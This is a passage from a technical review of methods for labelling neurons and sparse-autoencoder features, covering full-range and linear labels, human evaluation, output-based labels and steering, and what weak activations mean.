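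They applied the method to the last layer of ResNet18, an image classifier. Some neurons responded to related concepts across the bands. One responded to streets throughout, in increasingly specific settings as activation rose. Another neuron, however, responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different bands. They inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that about 85 per cent responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, whereas Mu and Andreas had found this for 31 per cent of neurons at the highest activations. The researchers warn that these judgements are subjective.

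In the weakest band, 93 per cent of neurons got a label such as "black OR blue OR grey", which fits some part of almost any photograph. The share fell to 37 per cent in the second band, 1 per cent in the third and zero in the top two. La Rosa and colleagues found the same kind of label in every band of an untrained network, where activations are essentially random, so they treat it as the search's default result when there is nothing to find. These results support labelling activations far below the top 0.5 per cent, but they also support ignoring the weakest ones.

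The weakest band still affected the model's output. Removing its activations changed 9.7 per cent of the network's predictions, while removing any of the other bands changed 11.6 to 13.8 per cent. But removing just the top 0.5 per cent of activations changed 12.9 per cent, so a defender of top labels could cite the same experiment.

The average overlap score also overstates the improvement. It rose from 0.08 for Mu and Andreas's method to 0.15 for the five bands, but the weakest band, whose labels are meaningless, had the highest score, 0.27, while the strongest band had only 0.09. And five formulas of three concepts each are a lot to keep in mind for one neuron.

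### A weighted sum of concepts

The number of concepts is one of the objections that Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, raise against the five-band method. They also wanted to cover the full range, having found that a neuron's strongest images account for only a small part of its effect on the model. Their solution is to write the neuron's activation as a weighted sum:

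s(x) = w₁·P(c₁|x) + w₂·P(c₂|x) + … + b

Here s(x) is the predicted activation on image x, P(c|x) is the probability that x contains concept c, each w is a weight, and b is a constant. Concepts with large weights account for strong activations, and concepts with small weights account for weaker ones. One neuron in the classifier ResNet-50 responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs. A weighted sum can include all three concepts, while a label based on the images that activate the neuron most strongly would leave out dogs.

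To find the weights, Oikarinen and Weng first need to know which concepts are in which images. They use either the dataset's own labels or SigLIP, a model that matches images with text and can estimate the probability of each concept. In the SigLIP version they start with about 8,400 candidate concepts. They then look for weights that minimise

(squared prediction error over the training images) + λR(w)

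The penalty R(w) is almost entirely the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Like the penalty in an SAE, it pushes most of the numbers to zero, and a larger λ sets more of them to zero.

The fit still leaves too many concepts to read, and it was unstable when pushed to leave only about five. A greedy search therefore chooses the final concepts. It tries the ten unused concepts with the largest weights, refits the sum with each in turn, and keeps the one that most improves the correlation with the real activations on a separate set of images. It repeats this until no concept improves the correlation by more than 0.02 or the label has ten concepts. The final weights come from a fit without the penalty. On ResNet-50, the average label has between four and five concepts, and labelling each neuron takes about four seconds.

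For one ResNet-50 neuron, the version using dataset labels produced this:

2.45·(decapod crustacean) + 1.30·(wind instrument) + 0.47

CLIP-Dissect labelled the same neuron "lobster", and MILAN labelled it "human hands". If a picture of a lobster dinner has a 0.95 probability of containing a crustacean and no chance of containing a wind instrument, the formula predicts an activation of 2.45 × 0.95 + 0.47, or about 2.8. It predicts about 1.6 for a picture of a trumpeter with a 0.9 probability of containing a wind instrument, and 0.47 for a picture with neither. An image certain to contain both would get only 4.22, but the neuron's activation on its strongest images is above 5.9. The formula can underestimate the highest activations, which older methods tried to explain, because it is fitted to all the images and most of them are not extreme.

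A sum also represents combinations poorly. If a neuron responded to dogs only when they were in snow, the sum would have to predict some activation for dogs on grass and for empty ski slopes. Mu and Andreas's formulas can express "dog AND snow" directly, but they don't specify how strong the response should be.

To test the labels, Oikarinen and Weng used a different SigLIP model to predict activations on 10,000 new images. On the last block of ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.38 for their SigLIP version, 0.29 for the version using dataset labels, 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.09 for MILAN. Because the best-scoring version and the test both used SigLIP models, they repeated the test with a model from the CLIP family. The SigLIP version's score fell to 0.30 but was still the highest.

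They also ran the network with the predicted activations in place of the real ones. Their best labels scored 0.07 on a scale where 1 means the network behaved as before and 0 means the predictions worked no better than the neuron's average. That is more than three times CLIP-Dissect's score, but the predictions are still close to useless as a substitute for the neuron. They suspect that much of the difficulty arises because many neurons may have no simple description.

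### Asking people about more than the top images

An automatic test can share a labeller's mistakes, so researchers have often turned to human raters. The raters usually check a label against the images that activate the neuron most strongly, which measures only recall. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this check leaves out images that activate the neuron weakly and images that fit the label but do not activate the neuron at all.

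They replaced this question with a correlation over the whole dataset. For each image, raters say whether the concept in the label is present, without knowing anything about the neuron. Write a for the neuron's activation on an image and c for the presence of the concept, 1 or 0. The score is the average over all images of

[(a − mean of a) / (standard deviation of a)] × [(c − mean of c) / (standard deviation of c)]

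A label's score is high when images containing the concept activate the neuron more than other images do, and it falls if the label is too broad or too narrow.

The difficulty is that labelling the whole dataset for one neuron and one label, with three raters per image, would cost about $600. A random sample is cheaper but tends to miss the concept. If the concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, a random sample of 90 will include an example only about 9 per cent of the time, and without an example no correlation can be calculated.

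Importance sampling solves this by choosing informative images more often and giving them less weight. SigLIP first estimates where the concept appears, and the researchers favour images for which this estimate and the neuron's activation would contribute heavily to the correlation. If they choose an image 50 times more often than a uniform draw would, they count it as one fiftieth of an image. This weighting keeps the favoured images from distorting the average, and the method gives the same accuracy with about 30 times fewer images.

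Raters also make mistakes, about 13 per cent of the time in a trial run. For a rare concept, these mistakes can outnumber the real examples. If a concept is present in 1 per cent of images and two raters both report seeing it in an image, the probability that it is there is only 31 per cent by Bayes' rule, whereas a majority vote would treat it as certain. Using Bayes' rule, with SigLIP's guess as the starting probability for each image, cut the cost by another factor of about five. Together the two savings reduced the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720. That paid for two raters to judge 90 images for each of 1,000 pairs of neurons and labels.

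Before spending the money, the researchers used an automatic test to choose five methods that describe a neuron with a single explanation. They limited Linear Explanations to one concept, so longer labels could not give it an advantage. In the automatic test on ResNet-50, this one-concept version reached a correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect. La Rosa and colleagues' five-band method, with all 15 of its concepts, reached 0.15, and Mu and Andreas's single formula reached 0.14. The researchers think the five-band method's list of concepts lacked many of the animal species that these neurons respond to.

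The human study covered 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, and Linear Explanations had the highest score on both. Its average correlation was 0.195, compared with 0.160 for CLIP-Dissect. The other three methods scored between 0.120 and 0.125. Two of them are recent and use large language models to write detailed descriptions. The researchers suggest that these descriptions were often too specific because they came from the images that activated each neuron most strongly. But CLIP-Dissect, which came second, also uses only those images.

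The study may have favoured the winning method, Linear Explanations. Two of the study's four authors had invented it, and it is fitted to predict activations over the whole range, which is what the study scored. The researchers also used SigLIP to help write the winning labels, choose the finalists, select the images and interpret the ratings. When they left SigLIP out of that last step and gave every image the same starting probability, Linear Explanations still led on both models, but by 0.02 and 0.03, not much more than the standard error of each score.

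A correlation of 0.195 also means the label accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variance in a neuron's activation, although rater mistakes probably lower the figure. Even the highest-scoring labels mostly fail the standard that a label should predict the component's activation on every input. Oikarinen and colleagues think the language-model methods might do better on SAE features, which are less often polysemantic.

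## The case for labelling by what a component causes

A label could predict a component's activation on every input without describing how the component affects the model's output. Some researchers argue that this effect is part of the component's role, and that no list of inputs that activate the component can reveal it. A component may even respond to a concept that the model never uses to predict the next token.

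*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and when active makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, these facts suggest a feature for metaphorical wars, such as trade wars, bidding wars and culture wars. Suppose the model reads "The two supermarkets cut the cost of milk again, starting a price". From the label "business competition", a reader could correctly predict that the feature is active here, but not that the next word is likely to be "war". The label "war" would help the reader predict that word, but it would also lead them to expect the feature to activate on accounts of battles, and an auditor might worry that the model has a component that promotes war.

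### Ablation and steering

To find a component's effect, a researcher changes its activation while the model runs and compares the output with the normal output. For a feature with activation f and direction d, the model's internal state x becomes

x′ = x + (m − f)·d

where m is the activation the researcher has chosen. Setting m to zero removes the feature, which is ablation. Setting m to a high value is a form of steering, and it works even on text where the feature would normally be inactive. The rest of x stays as it was, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

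A causal effect supports a label only if the effect is specific to the labelled concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures this in a toy model whose true concepts are known. It feeds in one concept, sets the matching feature to zero, and divides the drop in that concept's output by the average change in the other concepts' outputs. If the concept's output drops by 0.8 while the others change by an average of 0.02, the ratio is 40. A ratio near 1 means zeroing the feature affected that concept about as much as the others.

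Steering needs a standard strength because too strong a push can make the model produce the same few words whatever the prompt, and such output is easy to describe. Researchers therefore steer to a fixed KL divergence between the model's normal and steered predictions for the next token. This is the average of log(normal probability / steered probability), weighted by the normal probabilities. If a model normally gives two tokens a probability of 50 per cent each, steering that shifts them to 80 and 20 per cent has a divergence of 0.22, and a shift to 90 and 10 per cent has a divergence of 0.51. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used average divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. They also tried 1, but the text became more degenerate, and a feature for purchasing made the model write "purchase" over and over.

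### Labels from promoted tokens

A labeller needs a summary of the component's effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to produce one as a list of tokens.

VocabProj takes the list directly from the model's weights. At its last step, a language model multiplies its internal state by a matrix, called the unembedding, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores, called logits, determine the probabilities of the next token. VocabProj puts the feature's direction through the same step:

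w = U·LayerNorm(d)

Here U is the unembedding, LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it, and w contains one number per token. The labelling model reads the 50 tokens with the highest numbers and the 50 with the lowest and describes what they have in common.

VocabProj shows what a feature's direction would do if it went straight to the model's last step. It doesn't involve running the model, so it isn't an intervention, and it misses any changes the later layers make to the direction. This probably explains why VocabProj labels predict outputs less well for features in early layers. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reads a feature's input and output tokens from the weights, but treats them as predictions and tests each by intervention.

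TokenChange runs the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, first unmodified and then with the feature clamped to a high activation, and records the logits both times. The labelling model then receives the 20 tokens whose logits rose most on average and the 20 whose logits fell most.

Both methods need little computation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that finding the strongest activations for all the neurons in Gemma 2 2B takes about 140 times as much computation as VocabProj and about 390 times as much as TokenChange, even with a small sample of 25,000 short texts. But both methods can describe only effects that show up as particular words. A feature that tracks position in a sentence, for example, may promote no recognisable set of tokens.

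### Whether input labels predict effects

If labels based on a component's inputs also predicted its effects, there would be little reason to label the effects separately. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's input-based labels for GPT-2 XL predicted effects. They had already found that these labels had low precision and recall.

Their method copies a neuron's activation from one run of the model into another. For example, the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They record a neuron's activation on "The year after 2000 is" and insert it while the model processes the 2023 prompt. If the neuron carries the year, as labelled, the model should now answer 2001.

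Because a single neuron rarely decides an answer, the researchers changed groups of neurons. They selected the neurons in a layer whose labels best matched a concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations, and tested them on tasks that depend on it, such as converting units, changing a verb's tense or naming a capital. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as a random group of the same size, so the labels would usually not have helped someone choose which neurons to edit. Neurons with labels about numbers did better than chance.

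This is strong evidence against those labels, but weaker evidence against using inputs at all. Huang and colleagues also selected neurons by how closely their activations tracked the concept's tokens in the test prompts, and these neurons had far larger effects than the ones selected using GPT-4's labels. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons ranked this way accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. So, at least for these tasks, activations contained useful information about causes that the labels didn't capture.

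### Testing both kinds of label

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds on a larger scale. They took 4,160 features from Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 from Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, along with 2,560 neurons from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They labelled each one using its strongest activations, a method they call MaxAct, and also using VocabProj, TokenChange and several combinations of methods.

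In their input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. Each sentence's score is the feature's highest activation on any token, and the label passes if the average score is higher for the first five. The label fails if the feature does not activate on any of the ten sentences.

For the output test, the researchers steer the feature while the model continues three open-ended prompts such as "I think". They do the same with two random features. They then give GPT-4o mini the label and the three sets of text and ask it to pick the set that matches the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

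On features from Gemma 2's residual stream, the running state that every layer reads and adds to, MaxAct labels passed the output test 49.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for VocabProj and 54.9 per cent for TokenChange. MaxAct did better on the input test, but labels based on VocabProj and TokenChange data together scored 53.1 per cent, within 3.5 points of it. When the labelling model was also given the examples that activated each feature most strongly, the input score rose to about 67 per cent, about ten points above MaxAct alone.

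The researchers found that MaxAct was better on inputs and the other two methods were better on outputs in all four groups of their main comparison. The advantage on outputs is less clear in three further groups. Each cell in this table gives the input score and then the output score, in per cent. "MLP" means the SAE was trained on the output of the model's neuron layers.

| Source of the label | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | GPT-2 small, residual stream | GPT-2 small, MLP |
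|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56 / 50 | 44 / 44 | 40 / 34 |
| VocabProj | 20 / 48 | 24 / 43 | 6 / 38 |
| TokenChange | 25 / 53 | 25 / 43 | 6 / 37 |
| All three kinds of data in one prompt | 63 / 52 | 60 / 47 | 50 / 37 |
| The three finished labels joined together | 39 / 56 | 42 / 47 | 24 / 37 |

The margins of error are mostly between 2 and 3 points, so the three single methods are tied on outputs for GPT-2's residual stream. On inputs, however, VocabProj and TokenChange score far below MaxAct. An auditor who replaced MaxAct labels with labels from these two methods to save compute would get much worse results on inputs for these models, and might get no improvement on outputs.

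Combinations did best overall, though the gain on the output test was often small. Combining the raw data usually worked better on the input test, while joining the finished labels tended to work better on the output test. Part of the gain on the input test may come from longer labels, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest give Gemini more chances to include a word that activates the feature, since one such word per sentence is enough. The main exception was a more elaborate method for neurons, which beat every combination on the input test. It writes several labels from strong activations and keeps the one with the best simulation score.

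The output test also resembles how the output labels were made. TokenChange lists words that become more likely when a researcher amplifies a feature, and the test also amplifies the feature, then has GPT-4o mini look for the label's words or themes in the output. Even so, MaxAct labels beat guessing on this test by about 16 points on Gemma 2's residual stream, so the strongest inputs often indicate what a feature promotes. Six graduate students who rated labels for 100 features agreed with the general pattern, preferring MaxAct for inputs, VocabProj for outputs and the combination for both.

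The researchers read and compared the MaxAct and VocabProj labels of 100 Gemma 2 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 per cent of the features. For 23 per cent, the VocabProj label was a broader version of the MaxAct label. For another 23 per cent, the labels described different aspects that made sense together. One such feature responded to political events and promoted words for days, weeks and months. The labels of the remaining 13 per cent had no clear connection. These shares may not hold for the many features whose labels fail a test.

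### Reviving "dead" features

Features that have never fired, called dead features, can also be labelled by their effects. They make up as much as 29 per cent of the features in some of Gemma 2's SAEs. There are no activating inputs to describe, but VocabProj can still be used because it needs only the feature's direction.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as dead and used their output labels to look for inputs that would activate them. For each feature, Gemini wrote 150 sentences to fit the labels, and the researchers made another 1,450 prompts by combining promoted and suppressed tokens at random. Sixty-two per cent of the residual-stream features activated on at least one prompt, but only 9 per cent of the MLP features did. VocabProj had labelled one feature as being about gaming, players and game mechanics. A line about "player agency" and branching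 narratives activated it, and steering it made the model write about unbalanced games and a football video game.

One activation in 1,600 attempts is an easy standard to meet, and most of the prompts that worked were not natural text. In 73 per cent of the revivals, a single token after the beginning-of-text marker was enough, while the sentences Gemini wrote worked in only 12 per cent. So the experiment shows that many dead features can fire, but not that their labels describe what usually makes them fire. The result fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that far fewer features stayed silent on a corpus closer to the SAE's training data.

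### Features that are easier to describe by their outputs

Paulo and colleagues introduced the term "output feature" for a feature whose effect on the output is easy to describe. They found one in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. The feature's inputs have no simple description except that a word about reputation is likely to come next.

Proponents of labelling components by their effects expect the method to matter more as models improve. For example, a feature might activate when the clues in a detective story point to the gardener, and promote the word "gardener". A labeller would have to solve the mysteries to describe the feature's inputs, but its output is a single word. If a model can solve problems that the labeller cannot, the labeller may still recognise the answers its features promote.

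To rate such descriptions, Paulo and colleagues use an intervention score. They steer the feature at a fixed KL divergence and compare how well the label fits the steered text and the normal text:

S = average of [log p(label | steered text) − log p(label | normal text)]

To get the probabilities, the researchers give a language model the text followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of" and measure how likely it is to continue with the label. If "reputation" has a probability of 0.02 after the steered text and 0.005 after the normal text, that pair contributes log 4, or about 1.4. The researchers use 30 prompts for each feature, cutting each prompt off at the first token that activates the feature, and the model then writes up to eight more tokens. The method therefore steers each feature in contexts where it is naturally active, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues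 used the same neutral prompts for every feature.

Labels for trained features had higher intervention scores than shuffled labels or labels for a random SAE, which suggests that the score measures something real. In layer 32, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with scores from fuzzing, which tests whether a label identifies the active tokens. Features that were hard to describe by their inputs were, on average, a little easier to describe by their effects. The two scores rated separate labels, one written from inputs and the other from effects, so the correlation does not mean that a single label must do worse on one score to do better on the other. The scores had little correlation in layer 41 or in the early layers, where nearly all features had low intervention scores.

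Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, looked at where in a model each kind of feature occurs. They started with the 20 tokens that VocabProj's calculation ranks highest for a feature. Their input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they steer the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. They calculate

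P = (1 − r/V)·p

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. For a vocabulary of 250,000, even a rank of 1,000 reduces P by less than half a per cent, so the score is almost the same as the token's probability.

They scored 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, they tended to have input scores near zero and high output scores. In between, both scores were low. A feature can have a low input score even when its inputs are easy to describe. For example, the business feature that promotes "war" would have an input score close to zero, because it promotes different words from the ones that activate it.

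Two examples show how this affects the choice of a feature to steer. A feature in layer 8 has "primary" at the top of its list, activates on that word, and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When the researchers steered it strongly, the model mostly repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has "hair" at the top of its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

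The steering result supports the label "primary", because the later layers behaved as if they had just received that word. But it would be a mistake to expect the feature to make the model write about the concept in its label. Similarly, a feature that signals to later layers that the text mentions a lie does not necessarily make the model lie when an auditor amplifies it.

Some features score highly on both measures, and they too tend to promote the word that comes next. For example, one feature has "contact" at the top of its list, but steering it filled the text with "lenses".

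Selecting features by output score improved steering. Arad and colleagues counted how many of a feature's 20 listed tokens appeared in short steered texts. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing features at random made no significant difference. This measure is partly circular because the output score uses the same 20 tokens, but the researchers also used AxBench. That benchmark checks whether steered answers contain a given concept, remain fluent and follow the user's instructions.

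On AxBench, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. Arad and colleagues' headline claim is a two- to threefold improvement, but they measure it against the lower SAE scores reported by AxBench's creators, not against their own unfiltered results. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored above 1.07 in both layers. Because the benchmark pairs each concept with a particular feature, filtering out a feature also drops its concept. The filter therefore helps identify which labels are useful for steering but doesn't replace the others.

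A short description of a feature's effect also assumes that the effect is similar across contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the effect of steering can vary with the prompt and sometimes goes against the intended direction. It separates features into those whose effects are reusable across contexts, those with a few structured effects, and those whose effects are too diffuse to summarise. For a diffuse feature, a causal label based on ten prompts could be wrong for other prompts. Separately, forcing a feature to activate may produce effects that the feature never has in normal use.

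### Showing the effect in images

Changing a feature in a vision model may change a classifier's answer from one bird species to another, but that does not show which visual property the feature represents. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, multiply a feature's activation by a chosen factor in the parts of the image where it is strongest, then use a separate decoder to turn the altered state back into an image. A labeller can then compare a version with less of the feature to one with more.

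The images that activate one feature most strongly show birds with pale tails. The feature could represent the tail's colour, pose or prominence, or it could represent flight. When the researchers amplified the feature, the tail became whiter, which supports the colour interpretation.

They tested whether such pictures help to predict activations on new images. For each of 1,000 features, they chose five pairs of images that looked similar to the model overall but differed greatly in how strongly they activated the feature. GPT-5.6-Terra, a model from OpenAI, saw one of five kinds of explanation and chose the image with the higher activation. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers repeated this for four datasets and two vision models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. The table gives the accuracy for each kind of explanation, in per cent:

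| Dataset and model | Written label from the top images | Top images | Top images and reconstructions | Top and low-activation images | All three kinds of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB (birds), DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB (birds), SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
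| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Adding reconstructions to the top images improved predictions in seven of the eight settings, but by less than one point on average. Adding ordinary images with low activations improved them by five points. Adding reconstructions as well gained about one more point, so they contain some information that the other images lack. With DINOv3 on ImageNet, reconstructions made the predictions worse, with or without the low-activation images.

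The reconstructions are also imperfect evidence of what a feature does. When Gu and colleagues fed the altered pictures back into the vision model, the feature's activation moved in the intended direction only 64 per cent of the time. Because the test measures activations, it shows that interventions can help identify what a feature responds to, but it does not show how the feature affects the model's decisions.

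The benefit was smaller still for written labels. In a test on 200 features from DINOv3 and NABirds, labels based on the top images were 62.9 per cent accurate, rising to 64.7 per cent when the labelling model also saw reconstructions. Labels based on both top and low-activation images were 67.3 per cent accurate, and adding reconstructions to those images changed this to 67.1 per cent. When GPT-5.6-Terra saw the images themselves, the same addition raised its accuracy from 69.4 to 72.9 per cent. Gu and colleagues think a one-sentence label is too short to hold the extra detail.

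## Do weak activations carry meaning or noise?

A label based on a component's strongest activations doesn't describe its weaker ones. This omission is harmless if the weaker activations are noise, such as interference from concepts with nearly perpendicular directions, but misleading if they have a different meaning or account for much of the component's effect on the output.

However, an effect on a network's predictions is not evidence that weak activations carry meaning. La Rosa and colleagues found almost no meaningful labels for the weakest band of activations in ResNet18, but removing it still changed some of the network's predictions. Weak activations could also have a meaning but no effect, if they follow a clear pattern that later layers don't use.

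### How much the strongest images matter

Oikarinen and Weng measured effects, without regard to meaning, on the image classifier ResNet-50. They set each channel to zero, one at a time, and recorded how the network's answers changed on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. They define a channel's impact on an image as

I = (ΔAcc − ΔL) / 2

ΔAcc is the image's score divided by the number of images the intact network gets right. The score is 1 if the network is right only with the channel, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. ΔL is the loss on the image with the channel minus the loss without it, divided by the intact network's total loss. A positive impact means the channel helped.

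Suppose the intact network gets 40,000 images right and has a total loss of 50,000. If removing a channel turns a right answer into a wrong one and raises the loss on that image by 0.5, the impact is 0.0000175. If the answer stays right and the loss rises by 0.05, the impact is 35 times smaller. A channel can still have a large total impact if removing it slightly raises the loss on thousands of images.

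Top Impact is the share of the total that comes from the images that activate the channel most:

TI(β) = (sum of |I| over the top fraction β of images) / (sum of |I| over all images)

If every image mattered equally, the top 10 per cent would carry 10 per cent of the impact. The averages, in per cent, were:

| Images included, strongest first | First layer | Last block | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|
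| 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 13.6 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 12.4 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| 50 | 55.2 | 84.6 | 77.5 |

MILAN describes the top 15 images (0.03 per cent), and CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100 (0.2 per cent). Each method therefore bases its labels on images that account for less than 2 per cent of a typical channel's impact.

The same table gives some support to using top examples. Each of the top 15 images matters almost nine times as much as an average image, and more than ten times as much in the last block, so someone who can look at only 15 images should still choose those. But 15 images are far too few to account for what the channel does.

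The measure probably overstates the importance of weak activations. A hypothetical channel that outputs 0.5 on every image carries no information about any of them, but setting it to zero could change the network's answers across all the images. Some of the impact in the lower rows may come from removing a channel's usual level like this. Replacing the activation with its average, rather than zero, would avoid the problem.

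The result also doesn't carry over to SAE features, because setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. For a feature as rarely active as the "curve" component on Neuronpedia, the top 0.03 per cent of tokens would include every activation and therefore account for the whole effect. The useful figure for a feature is the share of the effect that comes from its strong activations and the share that comes from its weak ones, excluding text where it is inactive.

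### Same meaning, or a different one

To test whether a neuron's meaning changes with activation strength, Oikarinen and Weng divided the range from zero to each neuron's maximum activation into eight equal intervals, then plotted what share of the images in each interval belonged to each ImageNet class. Two neurons from ResNet-50's last block had very different plots.

Neuron 140 responds to birds across its full range of activations, with different kinds of bird at different strengths. A label based on its strongest images might name too narrow a group of birds, but it would still give a reader roughly the right idea. Neuron 136, however, responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs.

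Even neuron 136's strong and weak activations may have more in common than they appear to. The plot counts images by their ImageNet class, and the class of a husky in a snowdrift is "husky". If many of the dogs were standing in snow, the weaker activations would partly be responses to snow too. Comparing the neuron's activations for dogs on snow and dogs on grass would show whether they are.

A researcher tested a neuron in the vision network Inception v1 that detects curves of a particular orientation. Without seeing the activations, the researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing another way. The images came in equal numbers from each band of activation, so the rare strong activations were well represented. The groups separated cleanly by activation. Strong activations came from good curves, and weaker ones from curves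 that were too flat, slightly rotated or interrupted by an angle. Images with activations near zero were mostly straight lines. The lowest values, measured before the network replaces negative values with zero, came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

For this neuron, a weak activation mostly means "a bit like a curve", and the label from the strongest images remains a good description. But the neuron fires on about 11 per cent of image positions, nearly always weakly, and most of what activates it is not an obvious curve. When the researchers weighted each activation by its size, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the total. They attribute the rest to misfires and sorting mistakes. When they traced which parts of the images had excited the neuron, they found faint curves in some of the "unrelated" ones. In any study where a person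 judges weak activations meaningless, that person may have missed the pattern.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues found a similar gradient for a much more abstract concept. One neuron in CLIP, the model behind CLIP-Dissect, responds to Donald Trump in photographs, caricatures and effigies, and to slogans such as "Make America Great Again". The researchers collected about 650 images that activated the neuron to different degrees, sorted them into categories and estimated how likely each category was at each level of activation. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90 per cent of the images related to Trump. Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who worked closely with him, produced weaker activations.

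Somebody monitoring the neuron would need to know that it activates weakly for Pence, because an alarm with a low threshold would go off for him. But the weak activations hardly change what the neuron seems to represent. They suggest that "Donald Trump and people associated with him" is a better label than "Donald Trump". A neuron for mental illness behaves similarly. Clinical words and insults activate it most strongly, and ordinary sadness activates it less.

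*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also describes an exception, which its authors call the East Africa neuron. It fires most strongly for flags, country names and other national symbols, but its much more common medium activations are mostly for people of African descent. The researchers sorted more than 400 images for this neuron without seeing the activation strengths, to avoid biasing the results. They suggest the pattern arises because a flag is strong but rare evidence of a region, while a person's apparent ethnicity is weak evidence that is present in every picture of people.

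On that account, the neuron estimates one thing, whether an image relates to a region, from two very different kinds of evidence. The top label, "East African flags and country names", is still a poor guide for an auditor checking whether the model treats people differently by ethnicity. It sounds harmless, and only the medium activations show that the neuron usually responds to people's appearance.

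### Confounds in the middle of the range

A top label can also hide a shortcut, a cue the model uses because it happened to coincide with the right answer in training. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan, 2024) builds such a case with a small network trained to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart. In the training data, squares tended to be on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. In the version the paper describes most fully, about 60 per cent of the training images followed this pattern.

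They then ranked images by the network's raw score for "square". The six highest were all large squares, with no sign of a preference for the left. They also drew six images at random from those with scores near zero. Three of these were non-squares on the left, where most squares in the training data had appeared.

It makes sense that the shortcut shows up there. A large, clear square scores high wherever it is, so position has little effect on which images score highest. When the shape is harder to recognise, position can determine the score. Six images is a very small sample, but the researchers saw the same pattern at other levels of bias, including levels at which the shortcut made the network less accurate.

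They also turned the idea into a repair method and tried it on photographs of celebrities, which a network had to classify as blonde or not blonde. Blonde men made up only 1 per cent of the training data. Among the images with scores near zero, after removing likely labelling mistakes, the researchers found three clusters:

- people whose hair was between brown and blonde
- images with poor lighting or other oddities
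- blonde people with features that the network associated with men

Retraining the last layer on a balanced set of such images raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 47.8 to 85.5 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 95.4 to 90.9 per cent. On a dataset of land and water birds with misleading backgrounds, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 68.4 to 87.8 per cent.

This is good evidence that images in the middle of the activation range are useful, but its implications for hidden components are less clear. O'Mahony and colleagues studied output neurons and left hidden components to future work. An output neuron's label is known in advance, and a score near zero means that the network is unsure. A hidden neuron or feature may be weakly active for other reasons.

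### Reading language-model features without a label

In SAEs for language models, features often seem to activate weakly on text that is loosely related to what activates them strongly. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) gives two examples from a model that sorts news articles by topic. One feature's strongest activations are all on text about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones include text about troops in Afghanistan, threats from Pakistan and other international conflict. Another feature activates most strongly on the Space Shuttle and more weakly on space probes, the word "shuttled" in a sentence unrelated to space, and the phrase "like something from the USS Enterprise".

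Kerrigan and colleagues read this last example as being about the aircraft carrier, so they count it as unrelated to spacecraft. It could just as well be about the starship from *Star Trek*, especially as another weak activation is on the words "Star Trek fans". In that case the feature is still responding to spacecraft, and the activation looks like noise only because they misread the example.

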